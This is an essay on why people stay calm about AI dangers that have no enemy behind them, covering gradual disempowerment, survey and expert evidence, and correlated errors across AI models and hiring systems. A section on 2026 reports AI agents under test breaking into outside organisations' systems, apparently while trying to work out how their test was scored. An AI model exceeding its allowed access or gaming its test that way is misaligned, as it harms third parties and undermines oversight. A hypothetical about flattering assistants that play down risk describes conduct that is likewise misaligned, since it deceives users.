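Even if people do become alarmed, they may by then have lost the means to act. Voters who become alarmed late about climate change can still bargain with their votes, taxes and labour, but gradual disempowerment weakens all three. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why timing matters. Suppose the pressure people can exert equals their alarm multiplied by their influence, and that over several decades alarm rises steadily from 10 to 90 while influence falls steadily from 100 to 10. Pressure would peak at about 2,750 near the midpoint, then fall to 900 by the end, when alarm is highest.

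| Stage | Alarm | Influence | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Halfway | 50 | 55 | 2,750 |
| End | 90 | 10 | 900 |

Pressure peaks about halfway through, which supports the critic's view that there would be a good time to act. By the end, people are nine times as alarmed as at the start but can do slightly less about it. If alarm rose later than in this example, the best time to act would come later and the pressure would be weaker.

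The critic doubts that people's influence would fall so far, because people would still own the companies, land and machines, and the income from AI would go to these human owners. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than half. Human customers would still decide which films, news and ideas succeed. On this view the real danger is that a small group of owners and officials ends up with nearly all the power. The critic guesses that everyone losing control while AI systems faithfully serve people's aims is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't serve those aims.

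Gradual disempowerment would fit Gilbert's scheme more easily if most people lost influence and a few hundred kept it, because the majority could then be angry with those few hundred. But the critic points out that the few hundred wouldn't need to seize anything, because they could just let markets and competition run. That would put them in the position of oil company executives, whom Gilbert has come to doubt as villains.

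Competition also makes it hard to test Gilbert's explanation here, for the same reason as with the climate. Suppose a company can make a product for $100 with human staff and $70 with AI. If it keeps its staff while its rivals automate, it loses its customers, but any benefit to human influence is spread across society. Its owners could be terrified of disempowerment and still automate. Countries competing in trade and war face a similar choice. The critic thinks they could coordinate fairly easily, because only a few states and companies lead in AI. If they failed to, we still wouldn't know whether people had been alarmed.

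### The flinch

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, discussed the argument with people over about a year and a half. He says many of them were thoughtful and could engage with other arguments about AI risk, but they would follow this one for a while and then their attention would slide elsewhere. He calls this a flinch.

Some of the people Kulveit talked to moved to more familiar dangers, such as AI systems that seek influence. Others settled on a narrow economic question, such as whether machines would outcompete people even at giving massages. Kulveit also noticed people passing the problem from one institution to another. When he talked about jobs, they said the state would redistribute the money. When he asked why the state would bother, they trusted in culture and democracy, and when he raised doubts about culture, they turned to economics or government. Each reply is reasonable by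 itself, but Kulveit objects that all of these institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time.

Gilbert's account would explain only some of the flinches, those in which listeners swapped a danger without an enemy for hostile machines. It would not explain the question about massage, which has no enemy in it either. These listeners also weren't calm about AI, and some of them worked on its dangers for a living.

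Kulveit himself suspects that incentives explain the neglect, though he says he doesn't really know. He argues that the founders of the leading AI companies had other dangers in mind, and that their staff gain little by asking where the work leads if it succeeds. Researchers outside the companies have built careers and won grants on established topics, and when he wrote, he thought fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously.

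His account also relies on his memory of his own conversations. His co-authors didn't sign it, though he says some had noticed similar patterns. Anyone who fails to persuade a listener is tempted to think the listener is avoiding the point, and it is hard to tell whether someone who changes the subject is uncomfortable or unconvinced.

Other explanations don't involve discomfort. One AI safety researcher has admitted to an impulse to dismiss gradual disempowerment, having plenty of ideas about how to make AI systems follow people's aims but none about how to address this problem. Working on a problem with no obvious first step can take up years of a career, so a researcher may reasonably leave it alone even if it worries her.

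People may also find the scenario too vague. The critic did not avoid the subject, spending a couple of days on the paper and going through the economy, culture and the state in turn. But the critic found Kulveit and colleagues too abstract and wanted examples of incentives strong enough to make institutions act against people, such as an incentive to stop growing food. The critic also couldn't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose control when they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen to them.

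The critic then wrote the most convincing version of the scenario they could and found it more persuasive than expected. In it, AI companies compete to sell assistants that flatter their users and play down the long-term danger. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on aims of their own, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. This would keep people calm even if they had not evolved to be less alarmed by threats without an intentional enemy. It resembles the explanation of climate inaction in which companies pay to spread doubt, except that here customers would pay for the reassurance.

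### What worries the public about AI

If Gilbert is right, we would expect people to worry more about AI in the hands of someone who means harm than about AI that slowly takes over decisions. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) gives some evidence on this from a survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Participants rated how worried they were about eight possible results of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

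Respondents worried most that realistic fake photos and audio might influence an election. Almost 40 percent were extremely concerned about this and another 18 percent very concerned. Scams in which AI-generated calls or messages trick people into giving up personal information came next, with just over half very or extremely concerned. Respondents worried least about a robot that recommends cancer treatment, at 32 percent, and robots that care for the elderly, at under 30 percent. The threat to their own jobs ranked below both fakes and scams, as did a scenario in which young children come to prefer robot teachers to human company.

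The two greatest worries involve people who set out to deceive others, and the two smallest involve handing over care and decisions to machines, as Gilbert would predict. But 2024 was an election year, and many Americans had already received scam calls, so deception was a nearer and more familiar danger than robot doctors. Many people may also see a robot that looks after their elderly parents as a benefit. The list had no question about a hostile AI takeover, so it can't be used to compare worry about an AI enemy with worry about job loss or dependence.

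People who had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT worried less, scoring about a quarter of a point lower on the seven-point scale. If using AI reduces worry about it, gradual disempowerment could reduce alarm as it advanced, because it would happen through people's use of AI. The survey can't establish that use reduces worry, since people who worry less may be more willing to try the tools.

Unlike worry about the climate, worry about AI had not yet become clearly partisan in this survey. Neither Republicans nor Democrats stood out after Palm and colleagues controlled for other differences, so partisan identity can't explain these answers.

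### Human-like machines and warnings of danger

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether people see AI differently when a text makes it sound more human. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and asked for their views on AI before and after giving them seven or eight pages to read. The analysis covers the 815 people who passed a reading test.

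Most participants read neutral articles about either large language models, which are the systems behind chatbots, or the systems that recommend films and products. Each set of articles had one version that described the systems in human terms and one that didn't. According to one of the human-like versions, nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers instead to the mechanisms behind the models.

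Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace human workers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the wording has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive for the other, whether AI would match human teachers.

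Another 97 people read articles warning of severe harm from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, which means the data were that many times more probable if the readers' views had changed than if they had not. They were also less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. This second result is less certain because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, which could explain some of the change.

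Even these warnings, which apparently made people think worse of AI in general, didn't clearly affect the beliefs closest to gradual disempowerment. Views about whether AI would replace people at work hardly changed, and the result for loss of human control was inconclusive.

The experiment counts against the idea that making a threat seem human is enough to raise alarm, which Gilbert seemed to believe in 2007. It provides little evidence about enemies, because the human-like articles didn't depict one. They described machines that think and decide, and a reader can believe that a film recommender makes decisions without believing that it wants to harm her. Human-like wording might also have effects that build up over years of reading, which a single session of less than an hour can't measure.

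Readers of the warnings also described a chatbot conversation afterwards in more human terms. They may have picked up the vocabulary from the articles. But fear may also lead people to see a mind behind the thing that frightens them. In that case, alarm could come before the sense of an enemy, the reverse of Gilbert's order.

A direct test would keep the outcome the same and change only its cause. All participants could read that by 2050 AI systems make nearly all the important decisions in the economy and government, and that people can't take back control. One group would read that an AI had planned this, another that a company's directors had, and a third that it happened as thousands of organisations saved money. If the third group were much less worried, and less willing to support laws against it, that would be good evidence that Gilbert's point about intent applies to gradual disempowerment.

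### How experts rank the dangers

To apply Gilbert's standard to AI, it helps to know how much harm experts expect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

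The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), how severe the harm from each risk would be by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The table lists the five risks they rated most severe. The entries in the column on enemies are judgments based on the study's definitions.

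| Risk | Does it require someone who means harm? | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | No, though it may involve someone | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | No | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | No | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information spread by accident | No | 3.44 | 12.8% |

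Only one of the five requires an enemy, and the experts rated a reckless race between companies or states as severe as deliberate attacks. Specialists, at least, do notice dangers that have no enemy behind them. Kulveit's account includes concentration of power, which was also one of five risks that the experts gave more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe even when they assumed sensible precautions.

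The study's closest match to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people hand key decisions to AI or lose control over their lives to it. It was not among the five most severe risks, nor among the five that experts most often named among their top three concerns. One expert who did name it expected people to neglect it for the next five years, although they might still be able to prevent the worst in that time. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, or 5 percent with sensible precautions, and mentioned gradual disempowerment as a reason.

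The low ranking may come partly from the study's design. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm within five years, and a slow danger could do modest harm by 2030 but enormous harm by 2050. They also warn that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change doing so. If experts rated the slow danger lower because they couldn't picture it, Gilbert could cite them as an example, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they did so or simply judged that little would happen by 2030.

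One result doesn't fit Gilbert's argument. Relying too much on AI ranked only 20th in severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns, even though it needs no enemy and one expert described it as evolving silently. The two rankings aren't quite comparable, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose their top concerns from all 24.

The study also bears on whether people would have anyone to blame for gradual disempowerment. For most risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. They disagreed about loss of human agency. One held developers mainly responsible because they decide how much freedom a system leaves people, while another put the main responsibility on users who hand over their decisions. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many people share responsibility, nobody may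 take it. Shared responsibility could also weaken anger, because it is hard to stay angry at developers, regulators, employers and oneself all at once.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of the month, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

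Politicians reacted to these AI dangers, which people could date and describe as attacks. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Later that month the United States and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, and President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A slow transfer of decisions to machines has no single dated event for a senator to investigate.

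The reactions fit Gilbert's argument, but they are weak evidence for the role of intention:

- The break-ins were also sudden and already under way when people learned of them, and they had an obvious victim and well-known companies to blame. Any of these could have prompted the politicians.
- It isn't clear that the agents were enemies. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how their test was scored, which makes the damage look more like by-product harm.
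- The heads of AI companies were pressing for action in the same weeks. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the whole industry control its pace.
- Some official action had other origins. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies became public in September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

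The response was also fairly mild for a danger that had most of Gilbert's features. Trump had already dismissed calls for guardrails, saying that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and the accord he signed is voluntary and legally unenforceable. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks. But those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, while the agents broke into computers, so the difference in harm alone may explain the difference in response.

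## Whether the argument carries over to correlated error in AI

Correlated error is the other AI danger without an intentional enemy. Systems have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

Correlated error is a separate problem from a high error rate. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies and ten excellent job candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20 percent. If the companies reject different people, every candidate still has a chance elsewhere, but if they all reject the same two, those two end up without a job.

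Correlated error, unlike collusion, also requires no agreement to act together. Two programs that have never communicated can make the same mistake because they learned from the same data.

### Five reviewers

Suppose five reviewers check insurance claims. Each gets 10 percent of claims wrong, and the majority decides, so a decision is wrong only when at least three reviewers err on the same claim. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is:

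10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86 percent

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five reviewers err. If all five are copies of one AI model and always give the same answer, the majority is wrong as often as the model is, in 10 percent of cases. If the reviewers share one answer on half of the claims and judge the rest independently, the majority errs in 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 5.4 percent of cases.

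| Reviewers | Each reviewer's error rate | Majority's error rate | Claims on which all five agree | Unanimous decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.86% | 59% | 0.002% |
| One shared answer half the time | 10% | 5.4% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Copies of one model | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

A manager who audits the reviewers one at a time finds the same record in every row, so she sees no sign of a problem. If she compares them with one another, she finds less disagreement in the lower rows and would probably take that as good news. To discover the problem, she has to know the right answers for some claims and check whether the reviewers got the same ones wrong.

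Statisticians summarise the loss with an effective number of reviewers. If there are *n* reviewers and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, then:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the middle row, ρ is 0.5, so the five reviewers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Hiring more would help very little, because at this correlation the effective number of independent reviewers never reaches 2.

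### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. In a dataset of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if models picked wrong answers at random. In a dataset of 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent.

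Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same basic design. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. For a customer who used both, the second would have been little check on the first.

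Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who had never met would also share many of their mistakes on a multiple-choice test. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

In two studies from 2026, newer AI models acted as judges, a task closer to that of the five reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The nine judges supplied about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. The majority got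 72.0 percent of items right, and the best single judge got 71.8 percent.

Some items are harder than others, so even independent judges would tend to fail on the same ones. Kohli estimated each item's difficulty from how much the human labellers disagreed about it, and found that difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the majority's shortfall on this dataset. The true share could be larger, though, because people and models may find different things difficult.

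Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies. Each model picked the better of two responses with 91 to 93 percent accuracy, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 92 percent of the time, would be right about 98 percent of the time, while the majority vote of these three models was right 93 percent of the time.

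A faulty answer key could explain some of this correlation. If the key is wrong on a few items, good judges will all give the right answer and all be marked wrong. The more accurate the judges, the larger the share of their recorded errors that could arise this way. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation barely changed when they deliberately corrupted up to a tenth of the key, but they report this for ten weaker models, which made many more real mistakes.

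Models don't always fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while the models in another group correlated at 0.90. With so few tasks, a true correlation of 0.3 between Claude and Gemini would also fit the data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. How strongly two models correlate seems to depend heavily on the task, so anyone who relies on several models has to measure the correlation for that task.

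### People whom every system rejects

In the insurance example, correlated errors make the majority wrong more often. In hiring or lending, there is often no majority vote, and the harm falls on a person every company rejects.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. They trained groups of simple models on credit and census records, using the same people's records for every model in some groups and different people's records from the same source in others. Models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people, though not in every test. Error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

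Sharing a part does not always have this effect. Image classifiers that Bommasani and colleagues built from a large shared model failed the same people less often than those they trained from scratch. They suggest that the large model had learned from much broader data, which kept the classifiers built on it from picking up the quirks of one small dataset.

Commercial products also tend to fail on the same inputs. Toups and colleagues examined speech recognition services from Microsoft, IBM and Google on recordings of spoken digits. The services failed on 22, 26 and 47 percent of the recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent. Across all the products they studied, when one company's system improved, only 10 percent of the improvement came on cases its competitors were also getting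 wrong, although these made up 27 percent of the cases it could have fixed.

The best evidence from real decisions concerns pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants for 156 employers by how they played online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 3.4 million of these applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none. The algorithms turned down 42 percent of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, about one in 6,000 of these applicants would have been turned down for all ten.

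That comparison overstates the gap, because people who find a job stop applying, so those who apply ten times are probably weaker candidates on average. The researchers used a more careful baseline, built from the rejection rates these applicants faced, and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. They also examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which mostly did not share a vendor. In that experiment, the number rejected everywhere matched chance. But the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so there was no good reason for any of them to be rejected everywhere, whereas some of the real applicants may have been unsuited to all ten jobs.

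The exclusion was also incomplete. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through all 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs, and someone rejected ten times in a row has no way to know whether ten companies rejected her independently or all relied on the same vendor.

### When the better algorithm lowers everyone's results

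Companies might accept these harms to individuals if a shared algorithm helped them choose better people overall. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lead companies to choose worse people overall, even if it is more accurate than the human evaluators it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff, or use an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from the same list, along with any mistakes in it. If both use their own staff, the second firm judges the remaining candidates separately and may spot someone good whom the first firm missed.

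An example with invented numbers shows how this can trap both firms. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. Staff rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 59 percent. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| Choice | Average value hired by a firm using staff | Average value hired by a firm using the algorithm |
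|---|---|---|
| Both use staff | 6.21 | – |
| One uses staff, one the algorithm | 6.15 | 6.36 |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 6.17 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whether its rival uses staff (6.36 against 6.21) or the algorithm (6.17 against 6.15). So both switch, and they end up with worse hires than when both used staff (6.17 against 6.21). The climate problem has the same structure, since each country does better by leaving emissions cuts to others.

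The loss here is under 1 percent, and it is about 4 percent in an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan. If the algorithm is much better than the staff, the loss disappears and everyone gains. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a different market model that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

The harm to applicants is also in dispute. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that, without evidence, we shouldn't expect unemployment to be much lower if firms used different algorithms. A firm that can't hire the person at the top of the shared list moves down until it fills the job. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a job market with real résumés. When twenty firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, using randomly assigned language models, about 20 percent of applicants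 got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent when firms chose at random. But once the firms had to fill their vacancies, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

It is therefore uncertain how much harm shared algorithms do in hiring, and the harm may be small on average but severe for a few people. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that the harm may be hard to notice even as it happens, because no shock draws attention to it.

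### Gilbert's features and an error that nobody sees

Correlated error can harm people quietly for years or all at once. A hidden shared error continues unnoticed, as in the insurance example. In a sudden shared failure, many systems visibly break down together. The two differ greatly on Gilbert's list of features that make a threat alarming.

| Gilbert's feature | Hidden shared error | Sudden shared failure |
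|---|---|---|
| Intended | No | No, though people may suspect an attack |
| Morally offensive | Rarely, unless someone discovers whom it harms | Partly, if someone was careless |
| Imminent | Yes, but the victims don't know | Yes |
| Abrupt | No | Yes |

Like climate change, a hidden shared error has no enemy behind it and little that offends people, but its harm is already here. The harm also doesn't have to grow slowly, since a flaw may do the same damage every day from the moment companies install the system. People can ignore the error without getting used to it, because they never noticed it.

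This is a simpler reason for calm than any on Gilbert's list, and it would remain even if there were an enemy. Suppose a saboteur planted the flaw that makes the five reviewers err together. The reviewers' individual records would look the same, they would still agree often, and the manager would be just as calm. The saboteur could alarm people only after somebody found the flaw. Research on harm magnification suggests that they would then probably judge the damage to be worse than if it had been an accident.

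Moral offence works in the same way. Once researchers had analysed the pymetrics data, people had something to be offended by. Black applicants had sent about a quarter of their applications to positions whose algorithms favoured another racial group by more than American guidelines on discrimination allow. People have strong moral rules about racial discrimination, and there are laws against it. But in the 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found that shared failures clustered much more on particular individuals than on racial groups. People whom every system fails for no reason they have in common are unlikely to find one another, let alone protest together.

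### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company whose software protects computers against hackers, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services, however, and airlines grounded flights, banks went offline and hospitals cancelled appointments.

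The outage did not involve an AI model, but it had the same structure as the insurance example with five copies. A hospital with a spare computer was no safer if the spare ran the same software. Customers also had no warning of the flaw, because the software had worked well for months. According to CrowdStrike's later analysis, the mismatch in the code had been there since February, and several earlier updates had worked without trouble.

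Many people understandably suspected an attack at first, because screens failed at the same moment in airports, banks and hospitals. Data Center Dynamics quotes CrowdStrike's statement, "This was not a cyberattack." The company probably said this because people were asking.

Britain and Australia held emergency meetings on the day of the outage, even though officials had already said they saw no sign of an attack. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. In September a subcommittee of the House of Representatives questioned a CrowdStrike executive, who apologised. Delta Air Lines, which had cancelled about 7,000 flights, later sued CrowdStrike. Some of the anger was moral, since customers thought CrowdStrike should have tested the update properly, but hardly anyone believed it had meant to crash their computers.

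The outage is a clear case of people acting on alarm about a danger with no enemy. Polls before and after the denials could have measured how much an enemy adds to alarm, as could polls after an unexplained plane crash.

### The same route with an enemy

NotPetya is a good comparison because, like the CrowdStrike outage, it came through a software update that customers trusted. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It wiped computers across Ukraine and spread to international companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It hit far fewer computers than the CrowdStrike update, but it destroyed data as well as interrupting work. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting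 losses to anyone else.

| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike outage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone meant the harm | Yes | No |
| How it spread | Update to accounting software, then from computer to computer | Update to security software |
| Estimated cost | $10 billion worldwide | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies |
| Main official response | Public blame, sanctions and criminal charges | Emergency meetings and a hearing in Congress |

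Having an enemy changed the kind of response. In February 2018 the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military. The United States imposed sanctions the following month and charged six Russian officers in 2020. Sanctions can't deter a programming mistake, so the difference in response is partly common sense.

It is harder to say that having an enemy made the response to NotPetya stronger. The sanctions came almost nine months after the attack, whereas ministers met about the CrowdStrike outage within hours. NotPetya also looked at first like the work of ordinary criminals demanding a ransom, so few people knew on the first day what kind of enemy they faced.

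The CrowdStrike outage shows that a shared failure can set off a rapid official response without an enemy. Comparing it with the NotPetya attack can't show how much an enemy adds to the response, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. NotPetya destroyed data, mainly harmed a country already fighting Russia, and happened seven years earlier. CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers, so a milder response to the outage may reflect milder harm rather than the lack of an enemy.

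### Where Gilbert is right

Gilbert's points about imminence and abruptness apply well to sudden shared failures. People responded because the harm was already happening and had started suddenly. His point about intention applies less well, since people were alarmed even without an enemy, though the lack of one may have affected how long they stayed alarmed and what they did next.

The alarm over CrowdStrike did little to reduce the shared dependence that had made the outage so large. The company promised to test updates more carefully and release them in stages, and it reported keeping about 97 percent of its subscription business in the following months. Customers may have been sensible to stay, because the software also protects them from real attackers and switching is expensive. So a sudden failure can alarm people about one faulty update while leaving them calm about sharing a single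 supplier. If an AI company's model made decisions for thousands of organisations, they might likewise demand a correction to the model and go on using it.

Gilbert correctly predicts that people will stay calm about hidden shared errors, but his explanation adds little until someone discovers the error. His first two features may then matter a great deal, since people will probably care more if the error was planted or if it affected a group they recognise.

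The remedy for hidden errors doesn't depend on alarm. Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of cases with trusted answers and measuring which mistakes the models share. This is the kind of deliberate response Gilbert says people can make to threats that don't frighten them. It costs little, and an employer or a regulator could require it as routinely as a financial audit. Using more varied models involves a tradeoff. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent models roughly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the group's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A company that wanted independent opinions would have had to accept slightly worse decisions on that test in return for protection against a shared mistake that the test might not include.
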